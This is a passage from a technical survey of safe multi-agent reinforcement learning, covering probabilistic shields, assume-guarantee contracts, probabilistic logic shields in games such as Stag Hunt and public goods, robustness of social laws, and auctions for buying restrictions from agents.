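Adalat and colleagues ran into three tasks in which an agent cannot both guarantee its constraint and do its job if the other agents may do anything. In Pressure Plate, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Until the runner gets there, it must always have a way back. If the holders may step off their plates at any time, a door can close behind the runner. A mask that allows for this keeps the runner out of every doorway, so it never reaches the goal. In a warehouse task called RWARE, an empty robot must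 not stay in the way of one that carries a requested shelf, but no single move is guaranteed to clear the way, because the loaded robot may move in the same step. In Connector, agents draw paths on a grid and must keep off each other's reserved cells, but the owner of a cell has no action that keeps another agent out.

### Agents that behave randomly in a known way

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) considers a single learner among other agents that move at random with known probabilities. One test case is Pac-Man, where the learner collects dots in a maze and has to avoid ghosts.

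The program first counts how often ghosts in small mazes take each turn, depending on roughly where Pac-Man is relative to them, for example near or far and north or south. It converts these counts into probabilities and combines them with the map of the maze to be played to build a model. The model leaves out the dots, which affect only the reward. For one maze, this reduces the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². The program then calculates the risk of each action, meaning the probability that a ghost catches Pac-Man within ten steps if Pac-Man makes the safest possible choices afterwards. It doesn't look further ahead because errors in the model add up, and because over an endless game the probability of capture is often 1.

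The shield permits action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in this state,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 2%, the limit is 4%, and if it has a risk of 30%, the limit is 60%. The rule always permits the safest action, so the agent never runs out of choices. With a fixed limit of 5%, it would have none in a state where every action is riskier than that. But if some action has no risk at all, the relative rule blocks every action that has any. At the doorway, it would make agent 1 wait, while a fixed limit of 1% would let it enter.

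The table gives the results over 300 training games for each maze.

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without a shield | Games won with the shield | Average score without | Average score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 by 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 by 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 by 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield always raised the score, but it could not keep Pac-Man alive against several ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield that looks ten steps ahead cannot stop the ghosts from surrounding him. Another possible reason is that the program saves time by calculating the risk from each ghost separately. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a ghost at each end, each risk looks low because he can escape either ghost by walking away from it, but he cannot escape both. The shield also became less strict whenever the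 learner stopped making progress.

In a second test, a forklift shared a warehouse with other forklifts. Without a shield, it delivered all its packages in 16% of runs. Shielding only the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31%, and shielding eight crossings raised it to 71%.

### Calculating the risk on the way

The shield for the largest maze took about six hours to compute because the program had to evaluate every state in advance. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, evaluate only the decisions the agent is about to make. While the agent walks down a corridor, it has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. During that time, the program works out where the other agents might be when it arrives, extends the model a fixed number of steps beyond its arrival, and calculates the risk of each corridor it could enter next. The program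 can update these risks when another agent commits to a corridor, because there is then less uncertainty about that agent. The rule for blocking actions is the same as in the Pac-Man shield.

They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake tries to collect five apples first. With a lookahead of up to 17 steps, the calculation always took less than a second. With 20 steps, it averaged less than a second and took about three at worst, and with close to 30 steps it averaged more than ten seconds. The time grows exponentially with the lookahead, so the method suits agents that have a while between decisions.

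With a lookahead of 15 steps, the shielded snake never lost through a collision during training. After training, it won about 96% of games, compared with 54% for a snake trained without a shield.

All these figures depend on the probabilities in the model. If a ghost chases Pac-Man more often than it did in the data, the calculated risks are too low. The shield also ignores any turn that a ghost never took in the data. The Pac-Man experiments include a mild test of such errors, because the models came from smaller mazes than the test mazes. Neither study tested an opponent that changed its behavior after the designers built the model.

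The assumption is especially fragile when the other agents are also learning. Suppose two agents at the doorway each have a shield that assumes the other agent enters 1% of the time and allows a collision risk of up to 1%. Both shields then let their agents enter. If entering earns a reward, both agents may learn to enter every time and so collide every time, because each shield permits the behavior that the other assumes is rare.

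### A limit on the total risk

Even with correct probabilities, the relative rule does not limit the total risk, as the risk budgets in the previous section do. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show this with an agent that makes two choices and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk of disaster. Each choice is between a safe action and one that adds another 10% risk. If the total may not exceed 20%, the agent can take one risky action, which brings it to 19%, but not two, which bring it to 27.1%. The relative rule with δ = 0.5 permits both. At each choice, the lowest possible risk from that point on is 19% after the risky action and 10% after the safe one, and half of 19% is less than 10%.

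A budget prevents this, but Heck and colleagues prove that, for some problems, no shield can keep every policy within the limit and also leave every safe policy unchanged. In their example, the agent is equally likely to be sent to either of two rooms. Both rooms have a safe action and one that leads to certain disaster, and the total risk may not exceed 50%. A policy can therefore take the dangerous action in one room but not in both. When the agent chooses the dangerous action in the left room, the shield has no way to determine what the agent would have done in the right room.

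This is the doorway problem with two rooms in place of two agents. The shield must specify in advance which room to permit the dangerous action in, just as a social law must specify which agent may enter. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. Here, one saturated shield permits the dangerous action only in the left room and another only in the right. They also define a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about the room the agent did not visit and permits the action in neither room, and an optimistic shield, which assumes the best and permits it in both. In their experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted no more than a shield that allows only the safest actions, and the optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

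They also build shields that start strict and permit more as they record what the agent tries to do. These shields may change only between episodes, because a change during an episode could let an unsafe policy through even though each version of the shield was safe.

### Promises proved in a fixed order

A promise rules out some of another agent's behavior without saying how likely the rest is. The method for building proofs out of promises is assume-guarantee reasoning. The notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G if assumption A holds. For three components, the standard rule says that if

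⟨true⟩ C₁ ⟨G₁⟩, ⟨G₁⟩ C₂ ⟨G₂⟩ and ⟨G₂⟩ C₃ ⟨φ⟩

all hold, then the three components running together guarantee φ without any assumption. The order prevents circular arguments, since each proof relies only on promises that earlier proofs have established.

The usual rule applies to finished components, but learning agents change, so Brorholt and colleagues use the rule to build shields. The designer splits the safety requirement into a guarantee φᵢ for each agent i and puts the agents in order. The program computes agent i's shield on the assumption that agents 1 to i − 1 meet their guarantees and that all other agents may do anything. Because the shield accounts for every behavior consistent with the earlier guarantees, agents 1 to i − 1 can be retrained or given stricter shields without invalidating it.

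For the cars, the order runs from back to front. Car 1, at the back, guarantees that it will keep its distance from car 2 and needs no assumption about any other car's shield. Car 2 assumes that car 1 will not hit it, which removes the problem that previously ruled out a shield, and guarantees that it will keep its distance from car 3. Each car after the first relies on the car behind it, which it cannot see, much as human drivers do.

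Computing separate shields takes much less time than computing a central one. A central shield for three cars was less than 3% complete after 12 hours, when the researchers stopped the program. With the maximum gap reduced from 200 to 50 meters, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At 200 meters, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and the researchers could reuse it for the other eight cars because all the cars face the same problem.

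The designer still has to find the promises, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". In their second example, ten units in a chemical plant pass liquid to each other and to two consumers. No tank may overflow, and the two tanks that supply the consumers must not run dry. The direct supplier of one of these two tanks cannot always cover demand, so that tank also depends on other units not running dry. The designer therefore makes every unit promise to keep some liquid in its tank. This makes the shields possible but restricts eight of the units more than the safety rule does. Computing the shields took less than a second.

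The order also limits how many guarantees fail if an agent has no shield. If car 4 has none, the guarantees for cars 1 to 3 still hold because they do not depend on car 4. Cars 5 to 9 lose their guarantees, since car 4 might hit car 5 and stop it. A designer can therefore put the least reliable agent last in the order, where no other agent's guarantee depends on it. The uncontrolled car at the front is already last in the order. Brorholt and colleagues did not test a group in which only some cars had shields.

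### Learning one agent at a time

The promises also make learning easier. A car's reward depends on the car ahead, because it earns more by following closely. Without shields, its reward would also depend on whether the car behind hit it. The shields remove that dependence, so influence runs only from front to back.

Brorholt and colleagues use this for what they call cascading learning. They first train the agent that depends on no other learner, then fix its policy and train the next. For the cars, learning starts at the front, although the proofs start at the back. Each agent trains with the final policies of all the agents that affect it, so it doesn't have to adjust to neighbors that are still changing. The method does not apply if two agents affect each other.

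The researchers trained policies for the ten cars, using the sum of all the gaps over 100 seconds as the cost. The table lists the costs, and lower is better.

| Method | Cost for the cars | Cost for the chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading learning with shields | 26,435 | 172 |
| One policy for all agents, with shields | Close to that of random driving (71,871) | 292 |
| MAPPO without shields, best result | 16,854 | 291 |

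If the cost counts nine gaps at each of 100 seconds, the shielded cars kept an average gap of about 29 meters, against about 19 for the best MAPPO policy. The MAPPO cars drove that close by risking a crash, and in many other training runs, penalties for unsafe states pushed their cost above 100,000. The shielded cars had no violations in any test.

Cascading learning may not find the best result for the group, since each agent minimizes only its own cost. A car, for example, is not rewarded for helping the cars behind it. If each agent finds its own best policy and that policy is unique, the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning no agent can do better without another doing worse.

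### Promises proved all at once

Proving promises in a fixed order fails when two of them depend on each other. Suppose two robots take turns at the doorway, and each promises to be out before the other's turn. Neither can keep its promise if the other blocks its way out, so neither promise can be proved first.

A circular argument may not guarantee anything, since "robot 1 leaves if robot 2 leaves" and "robot 2 leaves if robot 1 leaves" are both true if neither ever leaves. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by allowing only safety promises, which, if broken, are broken at a definite moment. Suppose that whenever all promises have held so far, every action the shields permit keeps them all for one more step. Then no promise can be the first to fail, so none ever fails.

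A contract consists of one promise for each agent, written in the same temporal logic as the safety rules for a single learner. As it does there, the program turns each formula into an automaton and combines the automata with the model of the environment. It starts from the states in which no promise is broken and deletes losing states in rounds, as before, but with rectangles in place of single actions:

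Wₖ₊₁ = {x in Wₖ : some rectangle of joint actions leads from x only to states in Wₖ, whatever the environment does}

The program certifies the contract if the promises together imply the safety rule and the starting state survives the deletions. In each surviving state, it then picks a rectangle, preferring one with long lists, and gives each agent its own list as a mask.

Requiring a rectangle does not by itself remove any states, since a single joint action is already a rectangle. The harder requirement is that each agent can work out its own list at run time from its observations and knowledge of which contract is in force. Otherwise, the agents would need to communicate at every step.

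By the soundness theorem, the agents never break the safety rule if they start in a surviving state under a certified contract and always choose from their lists. As with any shield of this kind, the model must also include every possible outcome.

### Choosing among certified contracts

Several contracts may be safe but allow very different rewards, as with the two possible laws at the doorway. Adalat and colleagues therefore certify a library of contracts before training and let a program choose among them based on the reward each produces.

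The program treats this as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several slot machines without knowing their payouts. It runs a contract for five or ten episodes, records the team's average return, and then picks the contract with the highest value of

average return + β√(ln(1 + N)/N_C).

N_C is the number of times the program has tried contract C, N is the total for all contracts (at least 1), and β sets how much the program favors contracts it has rarely tried. The counts and returns lose 5% of their weight after each block of episodes, because the agents keep learning and old results go out of date. Suppose β = 1, one contract has averaged a return of 6 over a count of 10, and another has averaged 5.5 over a count of 1. The first scores about 6.5 and the second about 7.1, so the program tries the second again.

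The selection theorem guarantees that switching contracts in this way never breaks the safety rule if each contract stays in force for a whole episode, the episode starts in a state that the contract covers, and all agents keep to their lists. If the contract changed during an episode, the agents could be in a state from which the new contract does not protect them.

By the recovery theorem, if the best safe policy always takes the same joint action in a given state, and some contract in the library permits that policy, then the best policy available through the library earns the same reward. There is no proof that the agents will find that policy or that the bandit will settle on the right contract. The designer also has to make sure the library contains such a contract. One that permits each agent only its action in the best safe policy would do, but writing it requires already knowing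 that policy.

### Results on six tasks

The table shows how many contracts the program checked and certified in each task. In Flatland, trains share a track and must not block each other permanently. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents have to lift food together, and neither may try to lift it alone.

| Task | Learning agents | Masks possible without promises | Contracts checked | Certified | Certified and stricter than the safety rule |
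|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2 | Yes | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Flatland | 2 | Yes | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | Yes | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Connector | 2 | No | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | No | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RWARE | 2 | No | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

In three of the six tasks, separate masks can enforce the full rule without promises. In those tasks, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with such masks and came close to a central learner with a central shield. In the other three, separate masks could enforce the full rule only with the promises in the contracts. In Pressure Plate, for example, both holders promise to stay on their plates until someone reaches the goal, so the runner's mask can let it through the doors.

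The experiments provide less evidence about the bandit. It had only one contract to choose from in Pressure Plate, and no task had more than two certified contracts that went beyond the safety rule. Each setting had three training runs. Training with contracts took about as long as training with ordinary shields, not counting the time to build the library.

The tasks are also small, with two or three agents. The platoon has three cars with speeds from 0 to 2, whereas Brorholt and colleagues handled ten cars with speeds from −10 to 20. The difference arises partly because a proof in a fixed order lets the program work with each agent's limited view, while checking all promises at once requires the joint state of all agents, as a central shield does.

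### When an agent breaks its promise

If a holder in Pressure Plate steps off its plate, the door may close behind the runner, and the runner's shield cannot prevent this. In general, one agent without a shield removes the guarantee for the whole group, whereas under a fixed order the agents earlier in the order would keep theirs. Obedient agents can also collide if they follow different contracts. If a message is lost when the contract changes at the doorway, each agent may rely on the other to wait, and both enter. Adalat and colleagues require the agents to agree on the contract between episodes. They did not test agents that break their promises or have no shield.

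The worse a collision is, the more reliable the other agent has to be. Suppose agent 1 earns 1 each time it goes through the doorway safely and loses L in a collision, and agent 2 breaks its promise to wait with probability ε. Agent 1 earns (1 − ε) − εL on average if it enters every time, and 0 under the cautious mask. Relying on the promise is better only if ε is less than 1/(1 + L). If L is 1,000, agent 2 has to keep its promise more than 99.9% of the time.

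Redundant promises can reduce this exposure. In the example of the ten machines on a circuit that trips only when all ten run at once, a single broken promise can trip the circuit if only one machine has promised to stay off. If two have promised, both must break their promises. When each does so independently 1% of the time and the other machines are running, the second promise cuts the chance of a trip from 1% to 0.01%. It also halves the number of joint actions the machines can use, from 512 to 256.

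The program by Adalat and colleagues could certify a contract with redundant promises, but its bandit would not favor one for its redundancy. The bandit compares contracts by the reward earned in training, where every agent keeps its promises, so the comparison never includes the reward lost when an agent breaks one.

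## What self-interested agents gain or lose from a restriction (2024 to 2026)

An agent that keeps its promise to wait at the doorway gives up reward so that another agent can go through. Agents with different owners may not accept this, so it matters how much each one gains or loses from a restriction.

A restriction can benefit everyone. *D3C* (2020) describes a simulated road network in which drivers learn routes that suit themselves. Their trips are about 23% longer than the best possible when the network includes a certain extra road, but close to the best possible without it. This is Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's trip longer. A rule that closes the road helps all the drivers, but each of them would still use it if the others stayed off it.

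### Reweighting actions instead of blocking them

Most of the shields described so far either permit or block an action. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) makes an action less likely the riskier it is. The designer writes a small program of logical rules, some with probabilities attached, and the program calculates how likely each action is to be safe. In the paper's example, a car's sensors give a 0.8 probability of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating toward an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

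Let π(a|s) be the probability that the learner's own policy chooses action a in state s. The shielded policy chooses it with probability

π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s, a) · π(a|s) / P(safe|s),

where P(safe|s) is the sum of P(safe|s, a) · π(a|s) over all actions, or the chance that the learner's own policy acts safely. If every action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, the formula gives the same result as an ordinary action mask.

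In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag requires both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a hunter's policy chooses stag with probability 0.3, and the shield rates stag as 0.9 safe and hare as 0.2 safe. The policy's chance of acting safely is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. The shielded policy chooses stag with probability (0.3 × 0.9)/0.41 ≈ 0.66, and its chance of acting safely rises to about 0.66.

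Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never lowers this chance relative to the policy behind the shield. After reweighting, the chance equals the average of the squared ratings divided by the average rating, which is never less than the average rating itself. But the policy behind the shield keeps learning. If the hunter earns more from hare, it can lower that policy's probability of stag from 0.3 to about 0.09, and the shielded policy will again choose stag 30% of the time. As long as no rating is zero, a learner can reach any policy in this way.

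Yang and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that grows as the shielded policy becomes less likely to act safely. In their experiments, neither the reweighting nor the penalty was enough alone. Their method needs only a model of the facts that matter for safety, not of the whole environment. But *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that rules that look several steps ahead can be cumbersome to write.

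### One probabilistic shield for each learner

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each of several learners its own probabilistic logic shield. They use "safe" broadly, so a shield can also enforce a social norm such as cooperation.

Chatterji and Acar prove that the group's shielded policy is at least as safe as the policies behind it, but they measure each agent's safety by its own shield. If two robots meet on a path, and one's shield permits only keeping right while the other's permits only keeping left, both get perfect safety scores but always collide. The designer therefore has to choose compatible shields, as with the lists in a social law. Chatterji and Acar also note that their method improves safety in expectation but does not guarantee it at every step.

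They focus mainly on games with several equilibria, where a shield can determine which one the agents reach. Their results for the Stag Hunt imply that two stag hunters earn 5 each, two hare hunters earn 2 each, and if the hunters choose differently, the one hunting hare earns 3 and the other loses 1. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare.

With these payoffs, stag is the better choice only if the other hunter chooses it more than 60% of the time. If both hunters start out choosing at random, stag earns each of them 2 on average and hare 2.5, so both drift toward hare. With the ratings of 0.9 and 0.2, two hunters whose own policies choose stag 30% of the time actually choose it 66% of the time. Stag then earns 2.95 and hare 2.66, so each hunter does better by choosing stag. With these ratings, stag is the better choice whenever both hunters' own policies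 start out choosing it more than 25% of the time.

Chatterji and Acar used stricter shields than this. They trained pairs of agents with independent proximal policy optimization. Over five runs, unshielded agents settled on hare and earned 1.99 per round, while agents whose shields forbade hare earned 5.00. The second result follows directly from the payoffs, because such a shield leaves nothing to learn. But a self-interested agent loses nothing from the restriction as long as its partner is also shielded, because switching to hare alone would lower its earnings from 5 to 3.

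Another shield was meant to lead the agents to a third equilibrium, in which each chooses stag 60% of the time and earns 2.6. It looks at the agent's last 50 actions and rates an action as less safe the further its share is from its target share. Agents with this shield chose stag 58% of the time and earned 2.57. As printed, however, the shield should leave the policy unchanged. With only two actions, the share of stag is always as far from its target as the share of hare is from its own, so both actions get the same rating. The program used in the experiment may differ from the printed one.

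The comparison with unshielded agents also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), three algorithms reached mutual stag hunting in all 30 runs without a shield, while the others did not do so consistently. A lone stag hunter in that game earned 0 instead of losing 1, which lowers the threshold from 60% to 50%.

An agent restricted to hunting stag also depends on its partner. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained agents on a grid version of the Stag Hunt, then paired them with partners whose behavior was disturbed. Agents that had learned to hunt stag lost much of their return, while more cautious agents that had learned to hunt hare kept most of theirs. With the payoffs in Chatterji and Acar's game, hunting stag is the better choice unless the partner fails to cooperate more than 40%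 of the time. At the doorway, where a collision could be very damaging, relying on the other agent was a mistake even if it rarely failed.

### When an agent could gain by dropping its shield

In the Centipede game, two players take turns choosing to continue or stop while a shared pot grows. The player who stops takes half the pot plus 1, and the other gets half minus 1. If the pot grows by 2 each turn, a player who expects the other to stop next gains 1 by stopping first. Each player can expect the other to reason the same way, so in theory the first player stops at once, although both would earn far more by continuing.

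Chatterji and Acar let agents play up to 50 steps. With a shield that forbade stopping, the agents always played to the end and earned 100.5 per episode. Unshielded agents averaged about 42 with proximal policy optimization and 35 with one version of Q-learning, and results varied widely between runs. One reason is that two agents exploring at random both continue on only a quarter of steps, so they get through five steps about once in 1,000 attempts and rarely find out how much the pot can grow. An unshielded agent also does better with a shielded partner, because a partner that never stops removes almost all the benefit of stopping early.

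The conflict of interest is stronger in the public goods game. Each agent has some coins and either keeps them or puts them in a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and divides it equally among all agents, including those that kept their coins. Suppose five agents have 2 coins each and f is 2.5. Each contribution of 2 coins becomes 5, or 1 for each agent, so a contributor gets back half of its own contribution. If k agents contribute, each contributor ends up with k coins and each non-contributor with k + 2.

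With no contributors, everyone has 2 coins. If a shield makes one agent contribute, that agent ends up with 1 coin and the others with 3. With three contributors, even the shielded agents have more than 2 coins each, and with five, everyone has 5. But at every stage, a shielded agent could gain 1 coin by dropping its own shield while the others kept theirs. The group's average reward rises with each added shield, so the average alone doesn't show which agents pay and which benefit.

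In the two-agent experiments, f was drawn at random each round around a fixed average, and the agents saw its value before choosing. The shield kept a running estimate of the average and favored contributing whenever the estimate was at least 1. Shielded agents cooperated more steadily than unshielded ones and mostly earned at least as much. When the average was 0.5, shielded agents correctly learned to keep their coins but earned slightly less, because they missed the occasional rounds in which f was high.

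With two agents and an average between 1 and 2, this shield does not select an equilibrium, because each agent would earn more on average by keeping its coins, whatever the other does. Contributing is therefore stable only while the shields stay in place.

### Rules that contain the strategy

Chatterji and Acar also tested a Stag Hunt on a 5-by-5 grid, where two agents had 200 steps to hunt a stag or harvest plants. Each agent earned 10 if they hunted the stag together, lost 2 if it hunted the stag alone, and earned 2 for harvesting a plant. A weak shield applied only when an agent was next to the stag, and required it to attack if the other agent was there too. A strong shield required each agent to walk to the stag, wait there for the other and then attack.

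The table gives averages per episode. The counts cover both agents, so the rewards imply that each joint hunt counts twice.

| Shield | Plants harvested | Successful stag hunts | Failed hunts alone | Reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 13.7 |
| Weak | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 68.5 |
| Strong | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 386.9 |

The strong shield raised the reward to 28 times that of unshielded agents by specifying nearly the whole strategy, but this meant the designer had already solved much of the problem the agents were supposed to learn to solve. Failed hunts also became more common with both shields, because agents that go after the stag sometimes arrive without a partner.

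### Groups in which only some agents have shields

Chatterji and Acar shielded zero to five agents in groups of five. In the public goods game, the shielded agents always contributed. Shielding more agents increased cooperation, and it raised the average reward when the average of the multiplier f was between 1 and 5. When the average of f was 0.5, contributed coins lost value, so shielding more agents lowered the average reward. On the grid, the number of stags caught rose with each additional shielded agent.

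Some of this increase comes from the shielded agents themselves, which have to cooperate. To find out whether their behavior spread, the researchers compared agents that each had their own networks, agents that shared the network that estimates future reward, and agents that shared both that network and the one that chooses actions. Cooperation was generally highest when agents shared both networks. On the grid, two shielded agents were enough to make a group that shared both networks cooperate far more than groups trained in the other ways. Without shields, agents that shared both networks did worst.

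In the public goods game, sharing a network also made unshielded agents contribute when the average of f was 0.5, although contributing reduced their own reward. Agents with different owners would have little reason to share such a network. The result is more relevant to a fleet with one operator, but that operator could simply give every agent a shield.

Chatterji and Acar's formulas do not explain how cooperation spread in the public goods game. When a shield permits only one action, that action has probability 1 whatever the network computes, so neither the policy gradient nor the safety penalty changes the network. They write that the shielded agents still produce a learning signal, but that signal would have to come from another part of the program.

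The time needed to evaluate the method's logic program grows quickly with the number of states and actions, but only in proportion to the number of agents. An expert also has to write the rules, which is harder in complicated environments.

### Planning as if alone

The experiments with shields measure what agents earned in particular training runs. Shoham and Tennenholtz set a stronger requirement for a social law, that each agent be certain to reach its goals if everyone obeys. Fernandez and colleagues adapt this requirement to Markov games, replacing goals with expected return.

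They start by giving every agent a default policy, such as doing nothing. The single-agent projection for agent i is the decision problem that i faces if all the others follow their defaults. If d lists the others' default actions in state s, the probability of moving to s′ after action a is

Pᵢ(s, a, s′) = P(s, (a, d), s′),

where P is the transition function of the full game. The agent can then plan as if it were alone. With four agents and five actions each, it compares five actions in each state instead of 625 joint actions. The states still include the positions of all the agents, so the number of states does not shrink.

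Let Eᵢ be the highest expected return that agent i can earn in its projection. Fernandez and colleagues call this the guaranteed utility, though they note that it is not truly guaranteed, because the other agents do not stand still. The environment is α-robust if every agent i earns at least α · Eᵢ when all agents follow optimal policies for their own projections. An α of 1 means that the agents lose nothing by planning as if alone, and an α of 0.5 means that some agent may earn as little as half of what it expected.

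Two agents move on a two-by-two grid. The blue agent starts in the top left corner and earns 1 for reaching the bottom right. The red agent starts in the bottom right corner and earns 1 for reaching the top left. If they enter the same cell, they crash and earn nothing. For now, each agent plans as if the other were not there.

Blue has two equally short routes, through the top right or the bottom left cell, and red has the same two. Two of the four combinations put them in the same cell on the first move. No positive α is possible, since both agents may pick optimal routes and still earn nothing. Blue cannot protect itself by planning more carefully, because red can always choose the route that causes a crash.

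If a law allows only clockwise moves, blue goes through the top right cell and red through the bottom left. Both earn 1, so α is 1. Neither agent loses anything under the law, because the clockwise route is as short as the other one. A counterclockwise law would work equally well, but if each agent followed a different law, they would crash.

### Finding the worst combination of good plans

An agent may have many optimal policies, so checking every combination would take too long. Instead, Fernandez and colleagues' program first solves each agent's projection and lists the agent's optimal actions in every state. Then, for each agent i, it builds a worst-case decision problem in which a single controller chooses the actions of all the agents, including i, to minimize i's return, using only the listed actions.

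Let Fᵢ be the return agent i is left with. By Theorem 1, the highest α for which the environment is α-robust is the smallest Fᵢ/Eᵢ over all agents.

In the proof, the controller's best plan uses only actions from the agents' lists, so the agents could carry it out by each following an optimal policy of its own. The agent with the lowest ratio can therefore end up with Fᵢ, so no higher α is possible. Any combination of the agents' optimal policies is also a plan the controller could have chosen, so no agent earns less than its Fᵢ. The theorem assumes that agents act optimally in every state, including states they would never reach alone, because other agents may push them there.

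In the two-by-two grid, blue's list in its starting cell contains right and down, and red's contains up and left. The controller picks right for blue and up for red, the agents crash, and F is 0. Under the clockwise law, each list contains one action, so the controller can pick only that action, and F is 1.

The program's intermediate results are more informative than α for agents other than the worst-off one. Suppose two agents each expect 10 and get 5 and 9 in their worst cases. Then α is 0.5, which guarantees the second agent only 5, although the intermediate results show that it will get at least 9.

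The theorem is also relevant to mixing agents from separate training runs. Such agents could break a shared limit if their runs had reached different equilibria. If an environment has an α of 1, any agents that follow optimal policies for their projections can work together without loss, so an operator could in principle train each agent alone. Fernandez and colleagues did not train any agents.

### Clockwise traffic and slow driving

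They tested the method on grids with two rows and a varying number of columns. The penalty was 1 for each step and 100 for a crash. Each move succeeded with a fixed probability and otherwise took the agent to another neighboring cell.

When moves never failed, α was 1 if the agents drove in separate lanes, in the same or opposite directions. When the agents had to swap corners, α was low because each could change rows in any column without lengthening its route, and some combinations of these routes led to crashes. A clockwise law that also made the agents change rows in the last possible column raised α to 1. No law made α equal to 1 when moves could fail.

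In a second version of the grid, agents could also move slowly. Slow moves cost 2 and always succeeded, while fast moves cost 1 and could slip. An agent that plans as if it were alone considers that a slip may lengthen its trip, but not that it may cause a crash. A law that requires slow moves removes that risk for everyone.

The researchers compared the cost each agent could be sure not to exceed with and without this law. The results depended on the traffic.

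| Traffic | Effect of the slow-driving law when fast moves could slip |
|---|---|
| Same direction, separate lanes | No difference |
| Opposite directions, separate lanes | Lower cost |
| Swapping corners, with the clockwise law | Lower cost on short grids, higher on long ones |
| Swapping corners, without the clockwise law | Higher cost |

When fast moves never slipped, slow driving only added cost. The result for long grids is probably because the extra cost of driving slowly grows with every cell of the trip, while two agents going around clockwise are close to each other only part of the time. In the last case, slow driving did not help because the agents could still choose conflicting routes. Fernandez and colleagues suggest a law requiring slow driving only when another agent is near.

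A higher α does not by itself make a law better. A speed limit of 10 miles per hour would make traffic very predictable, but everyone would arrive late. The useful quantity is α · Eᵢ, and different agents may prefer different laws. The paper leaves the choice of law, including questions of fairness, to the designer.

### What the guarantee depends on

The definition of α assumes positive rewards, but the benchmarks use costs. If a trip costs 10 alone and 80 in the worst case, F/E is (−80)/(−10) = 8. A larger ratio here means a worse result, so taking the smallest ratio would select the agent that is harmed least. Inverting the ratio gives 0.125, which fits the scale from 0 to 1. The paper says a similar definition is possible for costs but does not state the formula behind its results. Even with positive rewards, α depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. If an agent expects 1 and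 is left with 0.5, α is 0.5, but a fixed bonus of 9 for taking part would raise α to 0.95 without changing what the agents do.

The default policy also affects the result. If red's default in the two-by-two grid were to stand still, it would occupy the cell that blue has to reach. Blue would expect to gain nothing from any plan, and the ratio would be 0 divided by 0. In the benchmarks, agents start outside the grid and enter it with a special action, so each can plan for an empty grid. Real robots may still take up space when they are idle.

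The method requires a known model of the environment and the optimal values for every agent. If the program has only estimates of these values, each with an error of at most τ, it can still compute a lower bound on α by adding to each agent's list every action that might be optimal given this error. The bound can become very loose. In the grids with a step cost of 1, actions that waste one step are added to the list once τ reaches about 0.5, and the controller can then use many more combinations to cause a crash.

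A learning agent explores at random and usually finds one good policy, but the theorem requires all the optimal actions in every state. Fernandez and colleagues suggest extending the lists to nearly optimal actions and estimating the values with reinforcement learning, but they tested neither idea. All their experiments used two agents on small grids.

The theorem also assumes that every agent obeys the law. An earlier measure, k-robustness, describes how well a set of norms works when a given number of agents do not comply. Fernandez and colleagues do not analyze whether a selfish agent would do better by breaking the law, or by exploiting the other agents, which plan as if they were alone.

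### Paying agents to accept a restriction

If a law benefits the group but harms some agents more than it helps them, the designer can pay those agents. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, 2026) treats a social law as something the designer buys in an auction. Agent i loses c(i) for each action the law forbids it in each state, and only the agent knows this amount. If costs were known, the designer would choose the law that maximizes its value to the designer minus the agents' total cost.

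Suppose a law at the doorway is worth 10 to the designer, whichever agent has to wait. Restricting agent 1 costs it 3, and restricting agent 2 costs it 1, so the designer should restrict agent 2, for a profit of 9. But if the designer pays whatever the agents claim as their cost, agent 2 can claim 2.9 and still be chosen. The designer can instead restrict the agent with the lower claim and pay it what the other claimed. Agent 2 then receives 3 if it is chosen, whatever it claimed, so lying cannot increase its payment.

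Wu and colleagues solve a harder version, in which the designer can buy several restrictions from each agent and knows how likely different costs are. They prove that agents in their auction do best by reporting their true costs and never expect to lose by taking part, and that no other auction with these two properties gives the designer a higher expected profit. Choosing the law is computationally hard, so they rewrite the problem in a form that standard optimization software can handle.

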